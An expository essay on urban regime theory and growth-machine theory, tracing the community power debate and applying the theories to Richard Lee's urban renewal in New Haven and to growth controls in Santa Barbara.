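# Urban regimes, growth machines and the capacity to govern

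## From who wins disputes to who can get things done

American political scientists developed urban regime theory in the 1980s to explain how cities govern themselves. It centres on cooperation between city governments and the private interests, especially businesses, that hold much of what those governments need. Smith, in the encyclopedia entry *Urban Regime Theory* (2019), calls it the dominant approach to urban governance in the United States since the 1980s. The political scientist Clarence Stone used the term *urban regime* for a durable and largely informal arrangement through which public officials and private partners make and carry out decisions. A related theory from sociology describes the city as a *growth machine*, a local coalition whose members share an interest in more intensive and more valuable use of land. Researchers later studied similar questions in school reform under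 the name *civic capacity*, the ability of different sectors of a city to act together on a shared problem.

These theories grew out of dissatisfaction with the older question of who held power in American cities. Scholars had argued over that question since 1953, mostly by looking at who got their way. In the 1970s, attention began to shift towards who could assemble the money, land, authority and goodwill a city needs to do anything difficult.

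### The community power debate

The argument started with Atlanta, which Floyd Hunter disguised as "Regional City" in *Community Power Structure* (1953). He described a small, stable group at the top of local society that launched policies privately, from its offices, homes and clubs. Business leaders could use their money and organisations to decide what the city would take up.

The political scientist Robert Dahl answered with a study of New Haven, Connecticut. *Who Governs?* (1961) found that different people had influence over urban renewal, education and political nominations. According to the summary in *Through A Glass Darkly* (Stone and Whelan, 2009), public officials, not an economic elite, made the major explicit decisions. Wealth, technical expertise and popularity each gave an advantage to a different part of society, and people without money had votes, which politicians wanted.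 Dahl called this "dispersed inequalities", and his school became known as pluralism.

Other critics thought that Dahl had looked only at the disputes that surfaced. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) described "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A researcher who only tallies wins and losses at council meetings will miss the grievances that never get that far.

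The dispute lasted at least 25 years, and no side won. The encyclopedia entry *Community Power Studies* persuasively explains that each camp could prove its own point without disproving the other's. Pluralists could show that no small elite controlled New Haven, while their opponents could show that poorer residents had little voice in governing it.

### Power as prevailing

Those who disagreed still shared an idea of what power is. The sociologist Max Weber had defined it as the chance of realising one's own will even against the resistance of others. Who Rules America's *studying power* sets this definition beside Dahl's, in which A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do.

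Bachrach and Baratz widened the search for power but still looked for it in conflicts. For them, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict and B gives way for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by holding out. They imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power over him, since their aims never clashed. If a second man rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force rather than power, because the man did not comply.

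Definitions like these almost guaranteed that the pluralists would win the argument. Compliance is hard to obtain, and it gets harder as one involves more people, covers more of their activities and asks more of them, so no single group can control a complex society. Stone (1993), in *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, accepts all of this but finds it uninteresting. If nobody has monolithic control anywhere, we learn little about New Haven from finding that nobody has it there. He also notices an inconsistency. If compliance is so hard to obtain, it is hard for governments to obtain too, so it is no longer clear how much a group gains by winning an election.

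Many projects fail without any opposition because nobody manages to bring the money, the site and the permits together at the same time. Looking only at who wins disputes also leaves these failures unexplained.

Stone therefore distinguished two meanings of "power." *Power over* is getting others to comply despite resistance, which he calls the social control model. *Power to* is the ability to accomplish goals by combining partners' resources, which he calls the social production model and developed in response to Dahl's own case. The distinction was not wholly new. *Studying power* similarly distinguishes "distributive" power, or who has power over whom, from "collective" power, a group's capacity to grow and produce. According to the page, there would be nothing worth fighting over without collective power.

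A mayor and a group of businesses who can rebuild a downtown together have "power to", a capacity that none of them had alone. This power is not always benign, since the people whose streets lie in the way may experience it as domination. *Community Power Studies* makes the same point about anyone such an alliance leaves out.

### A vote and a project

Suppose a town has an empty textile mill, and a candidate for mayor promises to turn it into a library and flats. Renters, parents and pensioners like the idea, and she wins comfortably. They are her *electoral coalition*, the groups whose votes win office.

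The morning after, she has the planning department and a say over the budget. She does not control the mill, whose owner is waiting for a better price. She also does not control the bank that would lend against the flats, the builder, or the foundation that might pay for the library's first years. If she can get these people to agree, keep them agreeing through several years of delay, and work with them on later projects, she and they form a *governing coalition*, the public and private partners who together can carry out a policy agenda over years. They can do this even if few of them voted for her. Their joint ability to bring together enough resources and cooperation to carry out an agenda is called *governing capacity*.

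Now suppose that the residents of the street behind the mill don't want the traffic, force a referendum and win it, so the mill stays empty. They have *blocking power*, the ability to stop a proposal, but they may not be able to carry out an alternative. Something like this happened in Kalamazoo, Michigan, where, as Stone reports, small property holders worried about taxes used a referendum to veto the city's redevelopment programme. In a study of who wins disputes, they would rank as powerful. But carrying out a redevelopment programme takes more than enough votes on one day. It also needs lenders, landowners and officials who stay with it for years.

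A city can also lack the capacity to act when nobody casts a veto. Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, lists the obstacles facing a mayor who wants better schools: a school board with its own elections and budget, a superintendent who answers to the board, a teachers' union that protects its members, courts that oversee spending on special education, and middle-class families moving to the suburbs. The schools can stay as they are without any of these defeating the mayor in a dispute.

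Stone argues that in cities generally, the coalition that wins an election is often not the one that governs. Elections still matter in his account because they decide who holds the public share of the resources, but officials have to assemble the rest themselves and then hold it together.

### Voters choose officials, owners choose investments

Regime theorists explain why the two coalitions can differ by starting from a division of labour that they take as given in a liberal society. In open, competitive elections, voters choose who runs the government, while private owners make most decisions about investment, including where to build, whom to employ, and what to lend and to whom. Stone, following the political scientist Stephen Elkin, describes a regime as the set of arrangements that bridges this division.

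City governments and businesses depend on each other. A city cannot keep its jobs and commerce without private investment, and businesses need things that only public authority can supply, such as roads and zoning changes. City hall is still the weaker party in one respect, because so much that shapes residents' lives is outside its control, including, according to Stone (2009), investment, the informal networks through which people find work, and migration. He concludes that pressuring the authorities is not enough for protest movements, and that the settlements they win may not last unless they also form durable relationships inside the system of governance.

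Pluralists had assumed that officials could govern through the authority of government alone, as long as they kept voters' support. Events in the 1970s made this hard to believe. During New York City's fiscal crisis of 1975, a Financial Control Board took charge of the city's debt problem, and Stone and Whelan observe that the role of economic elites no longer looked remote or minor. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued soon afterwards that the constant need for investment gives business a "privileged position" in public affairs.

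Paul Peterson came close to concluding that local politics hardly matters in *City Limits* (1981), where he argued that competition between cities gives each of them a single overriding interest in economic growth. Regime theorists disagreed. Stone conceded that local leaders play by rules they did not make, but they have options within those rules, and cities under similar pressures have ended up with very different results. The geographer Jason Hackworth has since criticized regime analysis for an "extra-economic bias", arguing that the institutions that control access to capital markets discipline cities far more tightly than regime theorists acknowledge. These positions differ mainly over how much room the economy leaves to local leaders, and settling that requires comparing cities rather than defining power.

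### Favour without pressure

Before he wrote about regimes, Stone tried to explain in *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making* (1980) why officials favour some interests even when nobody lobbies them. He argued that officials make decisions in a society where the upper strata hold a disproportionate share of strategically important resources. This leaves officials "situationally dependent" on upper-strata interests, and the dependence is a factor in everything they do. *Systemic power* is the advantage these groups gain from that dependence without having to apply any pressure.

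Stone notes in his 1993 article that a downtown bank may hold the city's deposits and lend it money, in addition to making its own loans and investments in the area. A finance director drafting next year's budget knows this and knows she will want the bank's cooperation again. The bank's president does not have to telephone her, and may not even know that she is working on the budget. A tenants' association with a claim on the same budget must organise and turn up repeatedly before she gives it the same thought. The 1980 article describes this as the system lowering the opportunity costs of exerting influence for some groups and raising them for others.

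Earlier writers had a similar idea, the "rule of anticipated reactions". Bachrach and Baratz illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects a majority to accept. A finance director who trims her budget because she dreads an angry call from the bank would also fit the rule. Stone held that such concepts left some patterns of influence unexplained. For example, the director may favour the bank because its help makes her own plans possible, even if she does not fear it.

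That situation involves no power by Bachrach and Baratz's test, because the bank threatens nothing and its wishes may not even conflict with hers. Stone kept the old critics' concern with inequality but dropped their requirement that power involve a contest. His article thus links the question of who wins disputes to the question of who can get things done. Once officials depend on what other people control, it becomes natural to ask what they can do together and who lacks the means to join in.

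The idea of systemic power is hard to test, though. An official may favour a large employer because she depends on it or because she thinks the voters want jobs, and her decisions will look the same either way. *Community Power Studies* concedes that power at this level is difficult to observe except by following events over a long period and comparing them with what might have happened instead. And if officials in every city depend on private wealth, systemic power alone cannot explain why only some cities carried out ambitious programmes.

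### The founding works, 1976 to 1989

The first of the works on which later research rests was *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976) by Molotch, a sociologist in California. He complained that scholars had written at length about community power and about what a city is, but had hardly connected the two subjects. He connected them through land, a commodity that brings its owners wealth and power, and argued that a common interest in growth unites local elites who may agree on little else. Stone's article on systemic power followed in 1980.

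The word "regime" entered the field over the next few years. Smith cites Fainstein and Fainstein (1983) and Elkin, whose *City and Regime in the American Republic* appeared in 1987, as stages in its development. That year Logan and Molotch also expanded the growth-machine argument into a book, *Urban Fortunes*, with chapters on places as commodities and on what homes and neighbourhoods mean to their residents.

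Stone's *Regime Politics* (1989) follows Atlanta from 1946 to 1988, a period in which the city's electorate changed far more than its governing partnership. Atlanta, which Hunter had also studied, became the main case for regime theory. Pierre (1991), reviewing the book, recalled that the study of community power had "vanished almost completely" after the early 1970s, and credited Stone with putting city politics back on the social science agenda. In 1993 Stone went back to New Haven, the city Dahl had studied in *Who Governs?*. By Hochschild's account, Stone carried on a dialogue with that book throughout his career.

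## New Haven: two explanations of one mayor's success

Richard C. Lee was mayor of New Haven from January 1954 until 1969. He rebuilt so much of the city that Dahl, who was gathering material there for *Who Governs?*, called the change "a minor revolution". This was awkward for a pluralist to explain, because if influence is spread among many groups that can each defend their own interests, those groups should be able to block a mayor with large plans. Dahl attributed Lee's success to political skill. Three decades later, Stone reexamined Lee's coalition and attributed the success to the partners Lee had and to what they found easy to do together.

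### The programme and its partners

The money came mostly from Washington. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government helped cities buy and clear land that local leaders had classed as slums, then resell it to developers, businesses or universities. The sociologist Domhoff calculates in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that by 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident, more than any other city. The next highest were Newark, with $453, and Boston, with $409.

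Lee kept this money away from the city's ordinary politics. According to Stone and Whelan, he made the redevelopment agency answerable to himself and not to the board of aldermen, New Haven's elected council. He could do this because federal and foundation grants paid for most of the agency's work, so the aldermen had little funding to withhold. His authority over much of the rest of city government remained limited, and he failed to win approval for a new city charter. Edward Logue, a Yale-trained lawyer, directed the redevelopment. Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who later wrote a history of the city, calls Logue's organisation "the Kremlin", according to *Summary Comments* (2010), a set of course notes on his book.

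The private partners were Yale, the banks and the larger employers. Lee put some of their leaders on a Citizens Action Commission, along with union officials and liberals, and boasted of having "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven". The first project was to clear Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between the university and the hospital. Federal rules required a firm private bid for the land before the city could sign a contract, and Yale made the bid because it was short of housing. The larger Church Street project was to replace much of the old shopping district with department stores, a hotel, offices and a car park. The federal government granted $13.3 million for it and lent another $25.8 million. When delays drove the developer out, Lee and Logue turned to Yale for a loan of $4.5 million.

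Stone puts the displacement at a fifth of the city's population, though the counts vary. QU Journalism's *How New Haven’s urban renewal in the 1960s continues to influence the city* cites 7,704 families, or 22,496 people, by 1969, which would be about a seventh of a city of 160,000. *Richard Lee’s Urban Renewal in New Haven* gives almost 8,000 people, which is close to the number of families, so someone probably confused families with people. The Church Street project alone removed almost 800 businesses.

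### Dahl's explanation

In Dahl's account, many people in New Haven already favoured a better downtown, but nobody had organised them. Earlier officials saw political risk and little reward in pushing for redevelopment. The business leaders who stood to gain could not agree on a plan, even under a Republican mayor who wanted their support. Lee, a Democrat, had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit, organize, plan, negotiate, bargain, threaten, reward, and maneuver endlessly" to bring them in.

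Dahl noticed that wealthy and socially prominent people took part in urban renewal far more often than chance would predict. But many of them sat on the Citizens Action Commission, which as far as he could tell mostly approved what Lee's staff proposed. He therefore counted the mayor and his officials as the leaders. He admitted that downtown property owners benefited especially, but thought this happened under a policy of "shared benefits to citizens in general". He also pointed to the high turnout of Black voters as evidence that residents with few other resources used their votes.

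The election returns fit this reading fairly well. Lee won by about 3,500 votes in 1953 and by 20,000 in 1955, a week after Washington approved the money for Oak Street. At that point, though, voters were rewarding a mayor for securing a grant and had not yet lived through the demolition.

Stone questions the pluralists' trust in governmental authority. He also questions their assumption that citizens' preferences exist before politics begins, so that a mayor's job is to find them and add them up.

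### Stone's explanation, step by step

Stone's argument starts with legal authority. A city can force an owner to sell land, which is one of the most coercive powers a local government has, but it cannot order a department store to open there. Stone argues that even coercion works best when an organised group wants it to succeed and watches whether people comply.

A mayor needs partners whose resources suit the job. Raymond Wolfinger, a research assistant of Dahl's who spent a year observing Lee's city hall, attributed the Church Street project's survival to technical skill, a talent for publicity, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with businessmen and Yale. Stone adopts this list, which does not include popular demand. A coalition that lacks the means to deliver its programme will lose its members, because they joined for the programme. Stone therefore sorts regimes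 by the difficulty of what they attempt, and he ranks redevelopment as not especially difficult.

It is less obvious why the partners should stay together, since theorists of voting have shown that coalitions tend to fall apart. Suppose three groups divide $90 by majority vote, and two of them agree to take $45 each. The third, left with nothing, can offer one of them $60 to change sides. Whoever is then left out can make another offer, so no division is stable. But this assumes that the $90 already exists. If the groups have to build something together to produce it, breaking up the coalition destroys the money.

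Working relationships are also hard to replace. Partners have to find one another, settle terms and learn whom to trust, and economists call the effort this takes a transaction cost. Yale's dealings with city hall are an example, though Stone does not use it. Rival developers complained to federal officials that the bidding for Oak Street was rigged in Yale's favour, and they got the site. Domhoff reports that Yale's officials were embarrassed and angry, yet Yale still made the Church Street loan in 1962. One would expect this if both sides had a relationship worth keeping, but it does not prove Stone right, because Yale had its own interest in the downtown.

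A governing coalition can give or deny people particular projects and rewards, depending on whether they cooperate. Stone calls these *small opportunities*. In New Haven they included jobs, contracts, new school buildings and housing for the elderly. They won the programme extra support and softened opposition to it. Anyone who stayed outside the coalition went without them. A rival coalition would have had to match them before it had anything to give, so the coalition that formed first had an advantage.

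Finally, pluralists took people's preferences to be fairly stable products of their place in society, while Stone thinks preferences are fluid, meaning that they can change with experience. He assumes that people attend mostly to what is familiar and concrete, but also like to be part of something larger than themselves, provided it is not a lost cause. Support for an aim then depends on whether it looks achievable, and whether it is achievable depends on how many people support it. A leader therefore has to persuade people both that the aim is worthwhile and that it can be achieved now.

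Money serves almost any purpose, shows results quickly and requires little trust between strangers. Projects that pay their participants along the way are therefore easier to organise than projects that do not, and people drift towards them. Stone suggests that business may dominate less because people accept its ideas than because of the "ease of cooperation around profit-oriented activities".

Lee's programme fits this pattern. It gave Lee, who hoped for higher office, a highly visible record. It also let ambitious professionals build their reputations, supplied patronage to the party, and offered Yale and the downtown businesses better surroundings. Only a small number of leaders had to agree, and the federal government was paying. A coalition to improve the schools would have had no comparable federal inducement and far fewer contracts to hand out. Stone thinks the city settled on clearance,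 and kept at it against substantial opposition, because "it was what could be done; it was what could be coordinated." He accepts that people in New Haven wanted the city revived, but thinks such a vague wish cannot explain either the choice or the persistence.

### Who pays for resistance

Stone borrows a contrast from the organisation theorist James March to show how this differs from Dahl's idea of power. In a *power-depleting* model such as Dahl's, A uses up money, favours or goodwill each time he makes B comply, so B's determination to resist limits A's power.

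In a *power-generating* model, the partners gain an ability to act that none of them had before. Each finished project makes the next one more credible and attracts people who want to take part in it. Those who refuse to cooperate then lose opportunities. A builder who denounced the Church Street plan would do little harm to Lee's coalition but would give up his chance of a contract. That prospect may persuade him that the plan has merit, without anyone threatening him.

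The builder can at least turn down an offer, but a family renting on Oak Street had no capital, land or expertise to bring to the coalition, which could clear the street without the family's cooperation. For such families, the partners' power to rebuild was also power over where they lived. Stone says that the first kind of power translates into the second, though not simply or directly, and in New Haven this happened in several ways. The coalition could buy and demolish property despite opposition. It could divide its opponents by offering some of them small opportunities. The agency did not answer to the aldermen, so residents who took complaints to their own alderman reached someone with little say. Small shopkeepers on Church Street learned from the newspapers that they would have to move.

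A narrow coalition also tends to overlook the needs of people outside it because, Stone argues, partners educate one another about their own needs. The housing figures are consistent with this. QU Journalism reports that the city demolished 5,000 homes between 1954 and 1966 and built 1,500. About half of the new homes went to elderly and middle-income residents, and 793 were luxury housing.

In May 1967 a national commission on urban problems came to New Haven to learn from its success. The historian Lizabeth Cohen describes the hearing in Literary Hub's *The Midcentury Battle to Save America's Cities From Crisis*, an excerpt from her book on Logue. Lee spoke first. Fred Harris, a 29-year-old who led a parents' association in the Hill, a poor neighbourhood, had not been invited, but he interrupted to demand that the commission hear the people affected by redevelopment. The commission made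 him wait until an invited expert had testified that neighbourhood people should participate fully. When Harris spoke, he wanted the housing, schools and jobs that renewal promised, and a say in deciding what they would be. Dahl's model does not easily account for a complaint like this, since Harris and his neighbours could already vote.

### What could be coordinated, or what powerful people wanted?

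Domhoff rejects Dahl's explanation and finds Stone's unsatisfactory too. He restudied the city using archives and Dahl's own interview transcripts, and concludes that Yale and the First New Haven National Bank ruled while Lee and Logue merely governed. He thinks that Lee was carrying out a programme that Yale and the downtown businesses already wanted, and that Stone's attention to what the mayor and his staff gained obscures who got the land.

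The two explanations predict different outcomes. If the wishes of powerful people determine which projects happen, the projects should match what those people wanted before Lee arrived, and should go ahead even when cooperation is difficult. If ease of coordination determines which projects happen, long-held wishes should go unfulfilled until the means are available, powerful people should fail when they cannot line up partners, and participants should aim for more once they have the means. Testing these predictions requires dated records of who wanted what, because people interviewed afterwards will remember having wanted whatever succeeded.

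Domhoff has the better evidence on the content of the programme. In 1944 the architect Douglas Orr, whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, recommended replacing the housing at Oak Street with roads, business premises, professional buildings and homes for medical staff and graduate students. The city did almost exactly that a decade later. In November 1953, about two weeks after Lee's election, Chamber of Commerce officers took him to lunch to explain the redevelopment programme, and according to their minutes they promised to do anything possible "to get a steam shovel starting work". Their behaviour makes it very unlikely that Lee had to drag businessmen into renewal.

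Yet the plan had gone unused for ten years, and its supporters were no less powerful in 1944. Domhoff himself lists what was missing: a route for the new turnpike, a court ruling that urban renewal was constitutional, better terms in the federal law, and a state highway department willing to pay for a connecting road that its engineers thought unnecessary. The downtown owners also failed to cooperate with one another, and a private scheme to rebuild the centre collapsed because some of them held out for higher prices. The evidence on timing therefore favours Stone.

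Cohen's evidence seems to support Dahl. Lee promised to set up the Citizens Action Commission within sixty days of taking office but needed nearly a year because he could not find a chairman. Logue later said that he and Lee could never find "standup businessmen" in New Haven. Domhoff replies that Logue and his allies went slowly on purpose to keep the Chamber from running the commission, and that both Lee and Logue had an interest in making their own roles look larger. One detail in the Literary Hub excerpt fits Stone's account better than Dahl's or Domhoff's. "One of the biggest men in the city" turned Lee down because he thought the project would fail, not because he opposed its aim.

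The bank's behaviour is harder to interpret. Lee's staff first brought it a fairly modest plan for Church Street, and the bankers answered that they would support the project only if it were really big. Domhoff reads this as an order from the people in charge. The transcripts fit equally well with the bankers wanting more as more became possible. The bankers said that relocating was not worth the trouble for anything small, and only federal money made anything large possible.

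Domhoff's strongest point against Stone is that redevelopment was easy to coordinate partly because people with influence in Washington had made it so. Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee, entered the Senate in 1952 and joined the committee that oversaw urban renewal. He helped sponsor the more generous law of 1954 and pressed the federal housing agency to approve Church Street, which one of Lee's officials called a "perversion" of the programme's purpose. Even without New Haven, Connecticut received $132 per resident, compared with $110 in Massachusetts and $70 in New York, which Lee's talents can hardly explain. His talents may still help to explain why New Haven itself received nearly eight times as much as the rest of the state, though Domhoff credits Yale. Stone mentions the federal inducements but treats them largely as part of the situation the partners found themselves in.

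A later episode supports Stone. *Poison Ivy* (Bowie 2009) describes how Yale tried in 1973 to build two new residential colleges and the city council vetoed them because they would cost the city tax revenue. Yale clearly wanted the colleges, but it needed the consent of the elected body that Lee's arrangements had bypassed. One veto cannot settle the matter, and Stone's formula risks being circular, since anything that gets done could evidently be coordinated. A fair test would rate projects in advance by how many consents each needed, whether money was available and how easily the benefits could be shared. It would then check whether those ratings predicted success better than how strongly powerful people wanted each project.

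The evidence from New Haven suggests that what could be coordinated better explains why the city chose redevelopment over other possible programmes and why it began when it did, while what powerful people wanted better explains whose land the city cleared and who received it. Dahl's skilled mayor matters in both explanations. Even Domhoff accepts that a capable administration may be the final ingredient a city needs to obtain outside money.

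### A capable coalition in a declining city

Lee's administration did much of what it set out to do. It cleared Oak Street, brought a Macy's department store downtown, moved industry to a new district at Long Wharf, renovated the Wooster Square neighbourhood and opened a modern community school there. When Lee saw that rebuilding did little for the poor, he set up Community Progress, Inc., an anti-poverty agency that grew to 300 full-time staff. Time's *No Haven* credits New Haven with pioneering, in the preceding decade, nearly every programme of President Johnson's Great Society.

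New Haven kept losing jobs and people. Its population had stood at about 160,000 for forty years but fell to 123,600 by 2000. *Summary Comments* cites Rae's figure that more than 50,000 white residents left between 1950 and 1970. The anti-poverty agency trained people for jobs the city did not have, and the new downtown mall eventually failed. In August 1967, three months after Harris spoke at the hearing, a riot broke out. The state engineers had also been right about the connecting road, which never carried the predicted traffic or got past the hospital. The city is still trying to repair the damage from that period through a project called Downtown Crossing (Planetizen, 2025).

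Rae's *City: Urbanism and Its End* (2003) compares Lee with Frank Rice, mayor from 1910 to 1917. The city flourished under Rice, a mediocre mayor, and declined under Lee, an exceptional one. Leo (2004), reviewing the book, finds that the contrast supports Rae's claim that forces beyond New Haven's control determined its fortunes: factories closed, cars and trucks replaced railways, and growth moved to the surrounding towns. Rae's conclusion that "urbanism" has ended is less secure. Shelterforce's *The Rebirth of Urbanism* (2005) objects that he defines the word by conditions specific to the industrial city, so its end follows almost by definition. Leo points to San Francisco and New York as cities where urban life plainly continues.

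This evidence does not show how New Haven would have fared without Lee. Leo credits Rae with showing that it is easier to condemn the demolition than to name an alternative that would have worked. Comparison with other cities helps a little. Connecticut Public (2019) reports that Hartford also kept losing jobs and population, and that renewal in Bridgeport, New London and Bristol fared no better. New Haven had the most money per head and perhaps the ablest staff in the country, but it ended up much like its neighbours.

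Stone's theory can accommodate this result because he defines a coalition's capacity by its agenda. Lee's partners had the resources to change land use inside the city limits, but not to keep a factory from closing or to make the suburbs accept poor families or share their taxes. Lee told the 1967 commission roughly the same thing, saying that he had too little federal money for what he was attempting, that the law did not provide enough new housing for the people he displaced, and that his authority stopped at the city line.

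## Santa Barbara and the growth machine

In Domhoff's account of New Haven, Yale and the bankers got the downtown they had long wanted. His account draws on the growth-machine theory that Molotch proposed in 1976. Molotch taught in Santa Barbara, California, where opponents of growth had recently won a majority on the city council. The city is therefore an example of what can happen when a growth machine loses.

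### From one plot of land to a city

Molotch begins with the owner of a single plot of land, who has a future in mind for it and gets richer if people can use it more profitably. The owner also has a stake in nearby plots, because an unpleasant neighbour would lower the value of their own. They may come to see that the value of all these plots depends on the prospects of the wider area. Molotch therefore sees any map as a mosaic of land interests, in which owners compete but can also join forces.

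People with a stake in local land form coalitions at several levels, each nested inside the next. Shopkeepers at opposite ends of a block compete for the bus stop, then take the same side when their city competes with another for a port. They keep the smaller quarrels mild because they expect to need each other later.

At each level the owners turn to government, often to the level above their own. Neighbours ask city hall for help, and a group of cities asks the state. Governments decide where highways, airports, campuses and defence contracts go, and the growth available at any moment is limited. Localities therefore compete to offer what employers want, such as low taxes, trained workers, police who protect property and little open conflict. According to Molotch, the public usually pays for the extra utilities and services that new development requires.

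Rivals therefore have a reason to cooperate. Two developers may support different parties and fight over the route of a highway, but both gain if their city gets one. Molotch claims, in what he calls an "extreme statement", that the organised effort to win growth is the essence of local government as a political force. He borrows the political scientist Murray Edelman's distinction between symbolic politics, which concerns the public moral issues that fill the headlines, and the less visible politics that determines who gets what. Molotch argues that people mostly enter local politics for the second kind and take up issues such as street crime partly to keep their positions. If he is right, a city can have fiercely contested elections that change very little about how it uses its land.

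### Developers, bankers and the newspaper

The people with most to gain from growth are property owners, developers and mortgage lenders, along with the lawyers and estate agents who serve them. Molotch cites a review of 39 studies, covering 61 communities, which found many businessmen among local leaders whatever kind of power structure the researchers reported. Their presence among the leaders does not show that they get the decisions they want.

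In *Power at the Local Level*, Domhoff built Molotch's idea into a theory of "growth coalitions". He places the banks at their centre because executives from the utilities and department stores meet the largest landlords and developers on bank boards. A gas or telephone company joins because more residents mean more customers. Building unions often join as junior partners, since growth determines where the construction jobs will be.

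A daily newspaper needs a larger population to sell more copies and advertising, and it cannot easily move to another city. Domhoff quotes a San Jose publisher of the 1950s who, when asked why he favoured building on orchards, replied, "Trees do not read newspapers." Because the newspaper gains equally from new residents in any part of the city, rival developers accept its publisher as a referee. Molotch thinks this explains why newspapers attack greedy individual projects and praise "good planning", which usually prepares a city for more growth.

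Universities can behave similarly. They may need a growing population to expand, and they depend on bankers and newspapers for money and good publicity. Factory managers have less at stake, because a national company can make its goods elsewhere. Domhoff uses this to explain why researchers found so few industrial executives among the top leaders of American cities. Manufacturers influence a city mainly through their ability to leave it, which makes local landowners eager to please them.

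According to McLaughlin's *Growth Machine*, the geographer Kevin Cox objects that growth machine theory relies on a firm's potential to move, while many firms depend on local suppliers, workers and customers. A threat to leave may still work if officials believe it, so researchers need to study what officials believe as well as where firms go.

According to Domhoff, Democratic party machines and the Socialist Party won many city offices between 1880 and 1920 with the votes of immigrant workers. Business leaders and reformers responded with changes that they presented as good government, including citywide elections, ballots without party labels and appointed city managers. Domhoff argues that these changes made it harder for candidates without money or a well-known name to win, and cites a study in which each reform was associated with lower turnout. By 1991, 75 percent of American cities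 held non-partisan elections. The reformers may well have wanted honest government too, but having fewer working-class councillors would have suited the growth coalition whether or not it planned it.

### Exchange value and use value

A place has an *exchange value*, what it earns its owner as property, and a *use value*, what it is worth to those who live in it. A tenant may value her flat because it is near her sister's home and her children's school. If a developer offers a high price to replace the building with offices, the site's exchange value rises, but if her landlord sells, she would lose the use value of her home and receive no share of the price to compensate her.

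Logan and Molotch developed this contrast in *Urban Fortunes*. They call people who live off the exchange value of places "place entrepreneurs" or rentiers. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, they define rent broadly enough to include what people pay to estate agents, mortgage lenders and title companies. Manufacturers profit by selling goods that customers may buy anywhere, while rentiers make money from "trapping human activity in place".

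Land also differs from most goods because nobody produces it. McLaughlin explains that Logan and Molotch regard its supply as fixed and each site as different, which gives owners as a class something like a monopoly. If the price of umbrellas rises, factories can make more, but nobody can make another plot beside the same railway station. An owner can earn more from a plot if the city builds a station nearby or allows a taller building, so rentiers make their living partly by influencing government.

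Logan and Molotch went further and denied that new housing lowers housing costs. Most economists who have since studied the question disagree. The question matters because residents who block new housing raise rents for tenants elsewhere only if that housing would have lowered them.

Domhoff treats the struggle between exchange value and use value as the basic conflict in local politics. He separates it from the conflict between employers and workers, which lets him explain why building unions can side with developers. But the same person can have an interest in both kinds of value. A homeowner who enjoys a quiet street also owns a house that is worth more because the street is quiet. Domhoff accepts that homeowners want their houses to rise in value, but thinks they care more about their quality of life. He also concedes that residents sometimes resist newcomers for racial, religious or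 ethnic reasons.

### How Santa Barbara limited its growth

In January 1969 an oil well blew out beneath a platform off Santa Barbara, and oil eventually fouled about 40 miles of beach. Molotch and Freudenburg report in *Santa Barbara County* that even the Chamber of Commerce denounced the oil industry. Hotels and shops needed clean beaches, so denouncing the industry was not yet a revolt against growth. But residents had already begun to fight over buildings. The Citizens Planning Association, staffed largely by volunteers according to the Online Archive of California, had been teaching residents about land use since 1960.

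In 1968 developers proposed El Mirasol, two nine-storey blocks of flats. They bought five full-page newspaper advertisements warning that the council would decide whether Santa Barbara moved forward or remained a "sleepy little village". The council approved a height of 107 feet, although the city's rules allowed only 45. Three residents then found a lawyer who would work for free, sued, and won because the city had broken its own ordinance. This account comes from Noozhawk, a local news site, which draws on a book by Sheila Lodge, a former mayor.

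In 1972 voters wrote height limits into the city charter. The City of Santa Barbara's *History of the City* (2011) explains that the council could not change limits set there. Candidates who favoured growth control won a council majority the same year. Molotch describes the Citizens Coalition behind that majority as a fusion of the city's traditional left, its counterculture and its environmentalists. The movement's supporters included professionals at research and electronics firms that sold to customers elsewhere. This fits his theory well, because people whose incomes do not depend on local land have less reason to want it built on. Whatever the university's administrators wanted, its students and staff supplied the opposition with voters, volunteers and candidates, which was not the part Molotch gave universities in general.

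The new council hired a task force, whose 1974 study, *Impacts of Growth*, found that a larger population would mean higher property taxes and utility costs for the city. New residents need police, roads and water, which can cost more than they pay in taxes. Consultants in Palo Alto had similarly calculated in 1970 that the city would save money by buying its foothills at full market price instead of letting builders develop them.

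Molotch co-wrote the Santa Barbara study with four others, so it is not independent support for his theory. He also mentions a contrary study but sets it aside because it counted only three services, in a city that had already paid for more schools, water and sewers than it needed. This criticism is fair, but it also limits his own conclusion, because growth costs a city less when it has spare capacity, and a place that has lost residents, like New Haven, may have plenty.

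The council then cut the permitted density of housing by half in much of the city and zoned for at most 85,000 people, about 12,000 more than lived there. TIME's *Another Vote for ZPG* (zero population growth) reports that residents voted overwhelmingly to require a referendum before any council could exceed that limit. In 1979 voters refused to connect to the state's water system, partly because they feared that more water would bring more building. In 1989 they capped new commercial space. Molotch and Freudenburg put the allowance at about 500,000 square feet over 20 years, while Smart Preservation's *Santa Barbara, California* puts it at three million.

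The city's main newspaper, the *News-Press*, behaved much as Molotch's theory predicts. It led the campaign against offshore oil and printed a daily count of days since the spill began. Yet it strongly opposed nearly all the growth controls and backed an eight-storey building whose top floor was meant for the paper's founder.

### What happened to people, jobs and house prices

The controls did not ruin the local economy. Between 1970 and 1990, the number of jobs in Santa Barbara County grew by 87 percent, while its population grew by 40 percent. These figures include the north of the county, which welcomed development, so we cannot infer from them how the city would have done without its limits. But they show that an area can add jobs quickly while its largest city restricts building.

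The effect on population is less clear. TIME reports that the city grew by only 0.58 percent in the first half of the 1970s, before the referendum and before most of the limits could have done much. By January 2005 it had 90,518 residents, more than the supposed maximum. Zoning limits the number of homes, though, not how many people live in each. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Slow Growth’ Has Come at a Cost in Santa Barbara* (2006) found poor families sharing rented homes with one or two other families.

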